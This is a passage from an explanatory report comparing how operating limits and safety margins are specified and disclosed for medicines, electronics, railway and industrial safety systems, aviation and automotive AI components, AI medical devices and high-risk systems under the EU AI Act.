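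*DIGOXIN tablets, for oral use* (2026), a label from A-S Medication Solutions, describes toxic levels of digoxin as "only slightly higher than therapeutic levels", although the published concentrations make the drug look safer than lithium. Digoxin tends to work less well below 0.5 nanograms per millilitre, and above 2 it is more toxic but no more effective. These figures are a factor of four apart, but symptoms of poisoning may appear below 2.

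Digoxin poisoning can also look like worsening heart failure, so a doctor might continue or raise the dose when they should stop the drug. The overlap also makes cases hard to count. In a large trial whose results appear in label text on DrugCentral, 2 percent of patients on digoxin were hospitalized for suspected digoxin poisoning, but so were 0.9 percent of those on a placebo. Without the placebo group, the researchers would have overestimated the harm by almost a factor of two.

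The labelling rule, section 201.57 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), requires drug companies to state several kinds of limit. Where appropriate, the label must give an upper dose beyond which safety and effectiveness haven't been established, or beyond which a larger dose doesn't work better. The first kind of upper dose shows how far the evidence extends, like the highest crosswind in which test pilots have landed an aeroplane. The label must also list contraindications, which are situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. It may include only known hazards, not theoretical ones, and must state "None" if there are none. A short list may therefore mean only that nobody has found more.

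The overdosage section of a prescription drug label must cover doses above the limit. It gives the single dose that ordinarily causes symptoms and the one likely to threaten life, using human data if there are any and otherwise animal or laboratory data. The evidence is often weak because researchers can't ethically overdose volunteers to find the lethal dose. Brodsky (2024), in *Overdosage Information in Prescription Drug Labeling*, notes that overdose data typically don't come from patients who took the drug as approved. He cites an FDA analysis that found an overdosage section in 77 percent of the labels it covered.

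Brodsky, an FDA official speaking for himself, also raised an unsettled question about tests above the approved dose. He imagined a drug that caused dizziness, vomiting and changes in mental state in early trials at a single dose of 100 mg, but not in later trials at 10 mg a day. The FDA then approved the drug at 10 mg a day. He asked whether the results at ten times the approved dose count as an overdose and belong in the overdose section of the label.

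Companies must also disclose some gaps in the evidence. The label must normally state if the trials included too few people aged 65 or over to show whether they respond differently. It must usually also state if nobody has shown that the drug is safe and effective in children. These statements warn doctors about a distribution shift between the patients in the trials and the patients they treat.

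FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) set the current format for drug labels. The company drafts the label and must agree on the wording with FDA before approval, after which anyone can read it online. The company must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant hazard, even if this has not been proven. Doctors in the United States may still prescribe outside the label, so its limits are more guidance than restriction.

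### Electronics

Texas Instruments' data sheet for the SN74HC00, a common logic chip, gives two sets of limits. The recommended operating conditions allow a supply of 2 to 6 volts, while the absolute maximum rating is 7 volts. Between 6 and 7 volts the manufacturer doesn't promise that the chip will work correctly, and long exposure near the maximum may shorten its life. More than 7 volts may damage it permanently.

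A 5-volt supply that is accurate to within 10 percent delivers at most 5.5 volts, which is inside both limits. A 6-volt supply with the same accuracy could deliver 6.6 volts. The chip would probably survive this and might work correctly on the engineer's bench, but chips from the next batch might not work at that voltage.

The 7-volt figure is a second limit, not the voltage at which chips break, so the gap between 6 and 7 volts is not the failure margin. One chip might survive 8 volts and another 9. The data sheet gives neither a breaking voltage nor the share of chips that fail at any voltage above the rating, so the buyer can't calculate the margin to damage.

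The international standard IEC 60134 describes rating systems that differ in who must provide the margin. Under the absolute maximum system, the equipment designer must keep every component within its rating even in the worst probable conditions, allowing for variation in the supply, the other components and the surroundings. Under the design-centre system, the component's maker has already allowed for ordinary variation, so a designer who mistakes an absolute maximum rating for a design-centre one will leave too little margin.

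A designer who exceeds the rating of a logic chip loses the manufacturer's assurance, but no regulator investigates. The finished product may still have to pass its own safety tests.

### Railway signalling and industrial software

A program can fail at a particular number. Swiss railway operating rules prohibit trains with exactly 256 axles. Many railways detect trains by counting the axles that enter a section of track and subtracting those that leave, and they treat the section as clear when the total is zero. The usual explanation for the Swiss rule is that some counters store the total in eight binary digits, which can represent only the numbers from 0 to 255. On these counters, the 256th axle returns the total to zero, so the signalling could report an occupied section as clear.

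Trains with 255 or 257 axles are safe from this fault. With 257, the counter would show 1 and the section would still count as occupied. The distance between an operating limit and failure has little meaning here, since adding an axle can make a dangerous train safe.

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, sets out how a supplier passes restrictions on the equipment's use to the buyer. The supplier must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the equipment is safe enough for a defined use. The safety case includes safety-related application conditions, which the buyer must meet for the argument to hold. These might cover cable length, the interval between inspections or staff training. A company that builds the equipment into a larger system must show in its own safety case that it has met each condition, or pass the condition on.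 A condition that no engineer can remove may become an instruction to drivers. If anyone along the chain drops a condition, the equipment's safety case no longer applies to the railway that uses it.

IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety electronics, requires suppliers to provide a safety manual for the same purpose. Take a controller that shuts off a gas valve in an emergency. Let λ be the rate of dangerous faults that its self-checks miss, and *T* the time between full tests. On average, such a fault stays hidden for half of that time, so the probability that the controller fails when the plant needs it is roughly

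λ*T* / 2

If λ is one fault per 10 million hours and the owner tests once a year (8,760 hours), the probability of failure is about 0.00044. This fits safety integrity level 3, the second most demanding class in the standard, which allows a probability below 1 in 1,000. If the owner tests only every five years, the probability rises to about 0.0022, and the same controller fits only level 2. The test interval is therefore an operating limit, and its effect on the probability of failure can be calculated from the figures in the manual.

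This calculation works for random hardware faults. For software, the standard requires a disciplined development process, as the aviation rules do, and the manual describes the configuration and interfaces that the software needs, any requirements it doesn't meet, and its known, unfixed faults. An integrator can design around these faults, but the manual doesn't show how many unknown ones remain.

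Safety cases and manuals usually go to integrators, independent assessors and, on a railway, the infrastructure manager or safety authority. Passengers seldom see them.

### How far AI resembles drugs and software

Drugs are a better model for an AI system than wings are, because researchers find most of a drug's limits by testing it on samples of people rather than by calculating from a design. If nobody understands how a drug works, the US rule requires the label to state this. A developer could similarly test a model on a sample of tasks for a named use, publish the failure rate in a document, and revise that document as reports of harm come in.

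The comparison with drugs weakens once the product is in use. An approved drug stays chemically the same, but a developer may update a model after a few weeks, and the earlier trial results are then for a different product. The range of kidney function among patients also changes little from year to year, whereas people keep finding new tasks for a model, and some deliberately look for inputs that make it fail. An AI system also has no dose. Task length might serve as a rough equivalent, but a short task may not always be safer than a long one.

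Software resembles AI more in the way it fails. A dangerous input can lie between two harmless ones, like the train with 256 axles, and every copy of the program shares the fault. An AI developer could also pass application conditions to a deployer, such as requiring a hospital to have a nurse check each of the system's decisions about emergency patients.

An engineer who knows that a counter has eight binary digits can work out that it will also fail at 512 and 768 axles. No written rule produces a language model's mistakes, so a developer who finds a wording that makes the model fail usually can't work out which other wordings will. A list of known faults in a learned system is therefore more like a collection of examples. The requirement to disclose gaps in the evidence may be the easiest part of these rules to apply to AI, since a developer can name the groups and tasks missing from its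 tests without knowing where the system fails.

In the table, only the drug rules call for a public estimate of the point of failure.

| Field | What varies | Who sets the limit | Is the margin stated? | Who is told | What follows when the limit is exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Pressure, temperature, working equipment | Plant owner proposes, NRC approves | Partly, through the bases | Operator, regulator, public | Automatic protection, repair or shutdown; after a safety limit, restart only with NRC permission |
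| Medicines | Dose, blood concentration, patient | Company and FDA agree the label | Often, through toxic levels and overdose amounts | Doctors, public | Doctor adjusts or stops treatment; label doesn't bind the doctor |
| Electronics | Voltage, current, temperature | Manufacturer | No, only two sets of limits | Anyone who reads the data sheet | Loss of the manufacturer's assurance, possible damage |
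| Rail and industrial control | Installation, configuration, test interval | Supplier, often with independent assessment | Failure rates for hardware, none for software | Integrator, assessor, sometimes a regulator | Safety argument no longer holds |

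## Rules for learned components in aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices

Regulators of aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices have begun writing rules for products with learned components. In most of these rules, they ask developers to state the conditions in which the component should work, and in several they also ask for an acceptable error rate within those conditions. They rarely ask how far outside those conditions the component could operate before it failed. The machine-learning rules for aviation are still drafts, but some of those for road vehicles and medical devices are already binding.

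### Aviation's drafts

According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, conventional methods for showing that an aircraft is safe assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. Engineers derive requirements for each system and part from requirements for the whole aircraft, then check that every piece of software traces back to a requirement. A neural network may contain thousands of numerical weights set by training, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement it fulfils.

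The same difficulty arises in failure analysis, where engineers normally list the ways a part can fail and work out how each would affect the aircraft. The FAA accepts that the abnormal behaviour of a learned component "may not be identified, or even identifiable". The named failure, which is the third part of a complete statement of a limit, may therefore be missing before anyone tries to measure a margin. As a remedy, the agency suggests extensive stress testing, first of the component and then of the system and the aircraft.

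EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that public comments had closed in March and the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave its date as 2026, but it had not appeared as of September.

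Companies that want approval sooner can use EASA's concept papers. EASA warns that the second issue, from March 2024, isn't definitive guidance and that following it doesn't guarantee approval. But the agency can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which sets out how EASA will treat a particular question in one certification project. The proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment from June to 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from written logic or knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the human may be far away or absent.

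### Limits for the system and for the learned part

EASA uses two nested sets of operating conditions. The operational domain covers the whole AI-based system, while the operational design domain (ODD) covers only the learned part and the data processing around it. Carmakers use ODD more broadly, to describe the conditions for the whole driving system.

One of the worked examples in the 2024 concept paper is a visual landing guidance system, developed with the company Daedalean. Suppose such a system finds the runway in camera images and has an operational domain of daylight, good visibility and distances up to 3 kilometres. The neural network receives pixels, so its operational design domain (ODD) must also include image properties such as brightness, noise and the size of the runway in the picture. A runway 30 metres wide seen from 3 kilometres spans 30 / 3,000 = 0.01 radians, or about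 0.57 degrees. If each pixel covers 0.02 degrees, the runway is about 29 pixels wide. A replacement camera with half the resolution would reduce that to about 14 pixels. The network would then be working outside its ODD even though the aircraft was still inside the system's operational domain.

Under EASA's approach, the developer's operational design domain (ODD) describes the range of each parameter, how often different values occur within that range, and how the parameters depend on one another. For example, low sun might be acceptable at 1 kilometre but not at 3. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint that proposes a method for writing ODDs, argues that EASA makes them central to its framework but gives developers no further guidance on how to produce them. Two competent companies could therefore define different ODDs for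 the same camera.

What EASA calls learning assurance starts from the ODD and replaces the traceability from requirements to code, which learned components lack. The developer first sets requirements for the data and shows that the collected examples are complete and representative of the ODD. It then trains the model and tests it on data not used in training. The tests must cover generalisation (performance on new inputs from the same domain) and robustness (performance when inputs are disturbed or unusual). The developer checks the model again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, explains that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

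Once the system is in service, a runtime monitor checks whether the system's inputs are still within the ODD. In the landing example, the monitor might measure image brightness and the apparent width of the runway, and withdraw the guidance when either leaves its range. According to EASA, authorities should also ask how the developer will detect gradual changes in the data, falling performance and misuse.

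The crew needs less detail than the engineers. EASA wants users, organisations and authorities to have enough information to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level of detail that fits the situation. A pilot might get "daylight only" as a written limitation and a warning light for everything else, since pilots cannot judge pixel noise by eye. This fits the older European rule that a flight manual should contain only limitations that a crew can observe. But EASA's paper mentions no required distance between the edge of the domain and the point where the system fails, so it has no equivalent of the 1.23 factor for the stall.

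Some pilots want to understand how an AI system works as well as its limits. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as arguing that the workings of an AI system must be open to scrutiny after a failure. In the association's view, the label "AI" doesn't justify less control or understanding.

### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

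The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", whose training ends before approval, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service. A learned system can go through safety assurance once, like other software, and must repeat it after each retraining. This is impossible for a learning system, which may have a new version after every flight. The agency regards learning systems as a research topic and thinks they may need new regulations, such as recurrent certification.

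A frozen system can still get worse if its surroundings change, as a landing system might if airports replaced their runway lights after it was trained. The FAA would handle this through the existing programmes for monitoring aircraft safety in service. It expects current regulations to be adequate for learned systems because they require manufacturers to show, whatever the technology, that equipment performs its intended function and that failures have acceptable effects. There are no accepted methods yet for showing this with machine learning, so the agency writes issue papers for individual projects and wants companies to gain experience in lower-risk uses first, such as small drones.

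Industry is meant to supply the missing methods in a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by the European body EUROCAE. The committee behind it was formed in 2019. The draft presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first edition to frozen models trained on labelled examples and excludes any component that needs design assurance level A or B. These levels run from A to E according to the worst effect of a failure. Level A is for catastrophic failures, and level C is for "major" ones, which reduce safety significantly but would not normally destroy the aircraft.

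The cap on severity restricts how much can depend on the component, whereas most operating limits restrict the conditions in which it works, such as weather or speed. Guidance for large aeroplanes allows a major failure condition about once in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one. A manufacturer may still be able to use a level C component in a more critical function if an independent, conventional part protects against its errors, in which case that part provides much of the margin.

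The presenters treated safety in machine learning as meeting set performance thresholds, with an accepted amount of error. That would provide an accepted probability of failure, which the stall factors lack. But the draft leaves out human factors, so it doesn't settle what pilots should be told about the errors.

Publication of the standard has been delayed. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development that month, and the working group's web page, *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026.

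### Road vehicles: declaring an ODD

SAE's driving taxonomy, J3016, defines the term operational design domain (ODD) but doesn't prescribe how to write one. ISO 34503 divides an ODD into three main branches: scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed). A developer can set numerical limits for many of these, such as a maximum rainfall of 5 millimetres per hour.

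A declaration of an operational design domain (ODD) also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't list. Suppose an ODD allows motorways in daylight and doesn't mention smoke. The car may drive itself through smoke from a field fire if unlisted conditions count as inside the ODD, but not if they count as outside. Treating them as outside is safer, but it can leave the system with almost nowhere to drive, because no list covers everything on a real road.

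Safety standards call for an argument that the operational design domain (ODD) is adequate. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers the ODD and what happens when the vehicle leaves it. It doesn't set a maximum speed or crash rate, so the developer must choose and defend such criteria. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the whole life cycle of developing and deploying the AI components themselves, according to SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026). The SAE document is an information report on testing such components and contains no mandatory requirements. None of these documents obliges a company to publish its ODD or safety case.

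### The numbers in UN Regulation 157

Among the rules for automated driving, UN Regulation 157 comes closest to an aviation-style margin. It applies to automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorway-type roads while the driver may look away. Manufacturers need approval under the regulation to sell such a system in countries that apply it. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed cap of 60 km/h, which an amendment raised to 130 km/h in January 2023.

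The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the sensors can detect other road users, and testers check the declaration. The required range is 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h and rises to 150 metres for 130 km/h. Compare these figures with the distance a car needs to stop, assuming a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, which is the boundary above which the regulation treats braking as an emergency manoeuvre:

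stopping distance = 0.5*v* + *v*² / (2 × 5)

At 60 km/h the stopping distance is about 36 metres, which leaves a margin of 10 metres within the required sensor range. At 130 km/h it is about 148 metres, and the margin is less than 2 metres. The margin would be wider with harder braking and narrower on a wet road. Under the regulation, the system should compensate when conditions keep its sensors from reaching the required range, for example by slowing down in bad weather.

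Another requirement names the failure explicitly. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle intrudes into the lane, is greater than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term comes from braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for a delay before the brakes take full effect. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a van enters its lane at 24 km/h. The closing speed is 10 metres per second and the threshold is about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. At 13 metres the car must not hit the van, provided the van's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand and it holds its speed. At 10 metres this requirement no longer guarantees that the car will avoid a collision.

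The formula is a public minimum standard, much like the factor of 1.5 for wings, but it doesn't show the gap at which a particular model would crash. It assumes that the car has recognised the van. A perception error can use up the whole margin before the braking calculation starts, so testers also need to examine how well the sensors and software recognise other vehicles.

When the system nears the end of its domain, it sends the driver a request to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins a manoeuvre to stop the car safely, unless there is a severe failure. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in that time. The operating limit must therefore be set well short of the conditions the system can't handle, or the system must be able to cope until the driver is ready.

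A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. UN vehicle regulations take effect about six months after adoption at the earliest, so this one could not bind manufacturers before about January 2027. The draft would require an audited safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service. It is meant to cover many kinds of vehicle and road, so a single formula like the one for cut-ins would be hard to write.

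### What California makes public

When California approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in June 2023, it published the system's operational design domain (ODD). The state's rules required the company to identify the ODD and certify that the vehicle could not drive itself outside it. The company also had to name common conditions, such as fog or wet roads, in which the system would not work or would be unreliable.

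The Department of Motor Vehicles announced the main limits. Drivers could use the system on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). The permit excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain and heavy fog. These exclusions do not specify how much rain the system can tolerate or what goes wrong in heavier rain.

Germany approved Drive Pilot for speeds up to 60 km/h in 2021 and a newer version for up to 95 km/h in December 2024. A driver who knew only the 60 km/h limit could not have told whether it was due to the sensors, the manufacturer's caution or the UN speed cap at the time.

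### Medical devices: error rates on the label

US rules for prescription devices require labelling that covers relevant hazards, contraindications and precautions. The FDA has added binding requirements for some types of AI software, including software that scans medical images for signs of an urgent condition, such as a stroke, and alerts a specialist. The labelling for this software must describe the intended patients, summarise the performance tests, and describe situations in which the software may fail or perform worse than expected, such as poor image quality or certain groups of patients. Of the parts in the five-part statement, this labelling gives users the limits and some of the failures, but not the distance between them.

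In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The authorisation covered adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of this eye disease. It also specified one model of camera, which made the image source an explicit operating limit.

In a trial with 900 patients, the software detected about 87 percent of those who had more than mild disease. The researchers had set a target of 85 percent in advance. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 82 to 91 percent, so the true rate could have been slightly below the target. If a clinic screens 200 patients who have the disease, it should expect the software to miss about 26 of them. This is the accepted failure rate when the software is used within its operating limits, on the right patients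 and with the right camera.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would extend this kind of information to all AI-enabled devices. It recommends that labelling explain the model's inputs and outputs, describe the development and test data, and report performance with its uncertainty. Labelling should also list known limitations, including patient groups too rare in the data to support a confident result. FDA guidance doesn't bind companies even in final form, and they may satisfy the law in another way. Under this guidance, a company that tested its device on too few older patients might be expected to disclose this, but it would not have to estimate how much worse the device performs on them.

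### Plans for changing an approved model

A predetermined change control plan lets a company update a device without a new application for each change. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled software two years later. A plan's three parts describe the intended changes, explain how the company will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

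Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new hospitals if the updated model detects at least 90 percent of fractures on a separate test set and does no worse on any listed group of patients. If an update detects only 88 percent, the company has to keep the old version. To sell the software for use in children, which the plan doesn't cover, the company normally needs a new authorisation.

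If each update may be one percentage point worse than the version before it, five updates can lower detection from 92 to 87 percent without any of them breaking the rule. A fixed floor, or a comparison with the version the FDA first authorised, prevents this. Developers who reuse one set of test images for every update can also gradually fit the model to those images, and the test results will then look better than the model's performance in hospitals.

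Such plans limit how a device can change, which the aviation drafts don't yet do for aircraft systems. Under the FAA's approach, every retrained version goes back through safety assurance. The FDA can review a retraining method once and let the company apply it many times, so the company keeps more of the evidence between reviews. The guidance recommends telling users that a device has such a plan and informing them about updates, since a doctor who has learned where the old version makes mistakes may be wrong about where the new one does.

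### Which rules bind

The table separates rules in force from drafts and voluntary documents. "Margin" here means a required distance from failure or a substitute for that distance, such as an error threshold.

| Rule or document | Status in October 2026 | Is a limit required? | Is a margin required? | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 and concept papers | Proposal and guidance | Yes, for the system and the learned part | Performance inside the domain, no distance beyond it | Regulator; users receive relevant limitations |
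| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft standard | Yes, including a cap on severity | Error thresholds | Mainly the regulator |
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where countries apply it | Yes, including top speed | Partly, through detection range and cut-in formula | Approval authority; driver through takeover requests |
| UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Yes | Developer chooses and defends it | Assessors or customers, with no duty to publish |
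| California's 2023 permit for Drive Pilot | Binding on the company | Yes | No | State regulator; public through a summary |
| FDA rule for image-triage software | Binding | Yes | No distance, but possible failures go on the label | FDA and clinicians |
| FDA's January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices | Non-binding | Recommended | Performance results with uncertainty | FDA and users |
| FDA change control plan | Optional, but the company must follow it once authorised | Yes, on permitted changes | Acceptance criteria for updates | FDA; users through labelling |

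### Failures inside the declared conditions

A common objection to ODDs is that they list external conditions, while a learned component can fail even when all of those conditions are met. The landing system might mistake a long, pale warehouse roof for a runway on a clear day, at a permitted distance, with a clean camera. The aircraft would still be within its ODD, so a warning that it had left the ODD would not sound.

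EASA's separate operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component partly addresses this problem. It requires the developer to describe the images as well as the weather, and it draws attention to rare cases. These include edge cases, which are rare on one parameter, such as a very short runway, and corner cases, which are rare on several at once, such as a very short runway in low sun. The developer can then look for examples of each and test the model on them.

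But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten parameters with five bands each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10 million, and a test set of a million images could cover only about a tenth. Testing every pair of bands is far easier, since there are 45 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total. That would find a failure caused by a short runway in low sun, but it could miss one that occurs only when the surface is also wet.

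The warehouse roof is a harder problem because "objects that resemble runways" may not be among the ten parameters at all. Robustness tests might reveal the mistake by chance. A monitor that compares the whole image with the training data, instead of checking each listed parameter, might also detect that something is unusual, but such monitors also make errors. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor detects 95 percent of unfamiliar images but also raises an alarm on 1 percent of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 images, it would produce about one correct alarm and 100 false ones, and a crew would soon learn to ignore it.

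EASA's framework includes measures to reduce the risk that remains after testing, such as an independent system that can take over. If a camera-based landing system mistakes a warehouse roof for a runway, a satellite-based position could show that the real runway is 2 kilometres away. This check works even if nobody anticipated that mistake, but it requires a second source of information that doesn't share the camera's errors. Software that reads retinal photographs often has no such source during the patient's visit, which is one reason its users need to know how many patients with disease it misses under the approved conditions.

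## What general AI laws, codes and standards require

The rules for aircraft, cars and medical devices each cover one kind of product, and their writers had some idea of how it fails. General AI laws have to cover both software that ranks job applicants and chatbots that answer questions on any subject. Most of these laws require developers to test their systems and report the results, but let the developers decide how good the results must be.

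### What deployers learn under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products, such as lifts, that already need outside approval under the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Others have a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or sorting emergency patients. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market.

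*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to supply instructions for use and lists the contents. The instructions must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that deployers can expect, and describe "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that level. A separate clause covers "known or foreseeable" circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

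Read literally, the "and" in the first clause would let a provider leave out a circumstance that it could have foreseen but had not confirmed. A court might not read it so narrowly, and the second clause, which uses "or", would cover many of these cases because a loss of accuracy often creates a risk to someone.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. In the provider's tests, the program recognised 94 percent of urgent patients when it had all their readings, 91 percent when one reading was missing, and 82 percent when two were missing. Under Article 13, the provider must declare an accuracy level, such as the 94 percent, and warn that missing readings may reduce it. The article doesn't expressly require the other two figures. A hospital that needs at least 90 percent couldn't tell from a general warning that it should not use the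 program when two readings are missing.

A regulator could take a stricter view, because the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and a warning without figures is arguably incomplete. But the provider could answer that a table of results for every combination of missing readings would not be concise.

Some items are required only "when appropriate", including the system's performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data, which are the closest thing in the article to an operational design domain. The provider must also describe any changes to the system that it planned before the first conformity assessment, much as a medical device manufacturer does in an FDA change control plan.

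*Article 15*, also in the European Commission's edition, sets the requirements behind these declarations. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with them. Providers may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. Providers must also protect their systems against attacks such as tampering with the training data or designing inputs that cause mistakes.

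Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which is a standard of effort rather than a required result like the factor of 1.5 for aeroplane wings. That wording gives no way to calculate a minimum acceptable margin, because what is possible depends on the system and on the techniques available at the time. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's robustness and cybersecurity provisions.

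The instructions are mainly for the deployer. *Recital 72*, in Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the Act, explains that deployers need information to understand a system's strengths and limitations because some AI systems are opaque and complex. Article 26 also requires deployers to take measures to use the system according to its instructions. If the triage program's instructions exclude children, the hospital must by law respect that limit, whereas a doctor in the United States may prescribe a drug outside its label.

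### What the authorities can see

The provider must also prepare technical documentation for national authorities and notified bodies. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's edition, requires this documentation to be much more detailed than the instructions for use. It must include test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people, and explain why the performance metrics suit the system. It must also cover accuracy for specific groups and foreseeable unintended outcomes.

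If the provider of the triage program tested it with missing readings, the documentation should therefore include the figures of 91 and 82 percent. But neither Annex IV nor Article 15 expressly requires the provider to keep removing readings until the program fails, as engineers load a wing until it breaks.

Article 9 of the Act comes closer to requiring an accepted probability of failure. Providers must test high-risk systems against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. For the triage program, the threshold might be recognising at least 90 percent of urgent patients, with 95 percent confidence. The provider chooses the threshold, and Article 13 doesn't require the instructions to include it.

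For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It keeps the documentation available to authorities, who may never ask for it. The main exception is biometric identification and similar systems, which sometimes need a notified body. A program that is also a medical device follows the assessment procedure for devices, which often involves an outside body.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to add an explicit duty to report failure modes. A company that rebrands a high-risk system, modifies it substantially or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its new provider. The original provider must then, where relevant, inform the new one about "known limitations and failure modes", and can be fined for not doing so. The duty resembles the way railway suppliers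 pass on application conditions, but it doesn't cover deployers or the public. It also doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

### What the public can look up

Most instructions for use in the Annex III categories should become public. *Annex VIII* (European Commission) requires providers to include electronic instructions when they register a high-risk system in an EU database. *Article 71* (European Commission) requires the information in that database to be publicly available and easy to navigate, with some exceptions. A rejected job applicant who knew which software the employer used to rank applications could then look up its declared accuracy.

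Providers don't have to upload instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control. Safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, are registered in national databases rather than the EU database, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The EU database also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift.

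A provider that considers its Annex III system not to be high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task, must still register the system and say which exemption applies, but does not have to upload instructions. The database never includes the technical documentation, so the public can see the declared accuracy but not the test logs behind it.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

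The Digital Omnibus postponed all the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

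One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Such a standard could give "appropriate" accuracy a more definite meaning.

CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for the standards, missed a deadline in autumn 2025 and then aimed for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip the final vote if the earlier consultation, called the enquiry, had a positive result. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the standard's next version. So even if the bodies accepted a comment that a draft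 was too vague about robustness, they might still publish the vague version first.

By July 2026 the European standards bodies had published EN 18286, on quality management systems, but the other main standards for the AI Act were still in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The standards on accuracy and robustness, which matter most for limits and margins, were behind some of the others. DIN, the German standards body, lists a July draft of the part on logging in its catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and it added a draft on human oversight in September. But it gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of its projects on accuracy and robustness.

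According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must still review each published standard before listing it in the EU's Official Journal, and only a listed standard gives a presumption of conformity.

Even the finished standards may not prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) wrote in 2024 that this may not be possible. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* describes the standards' main goal as setting general requirements for how providers choose their own metrics and thresholds and show that they are appropriate. More specific standards are in development for some systems, such as computer vision. The accuracy part of the standards is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

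It makes sense to let providers set their own thresholds, because an accuracy of 94 percent may be fine for software that suggests job adverts but unacceptable for software that sorts emergency patients. But a provider could run its tests first, see 88 percent, and then find reasons why 85 percent is an appropriate threshold. A standard could make this harder by requiring providers to set and justify the threshold before testing, in line with Article 9.

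### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

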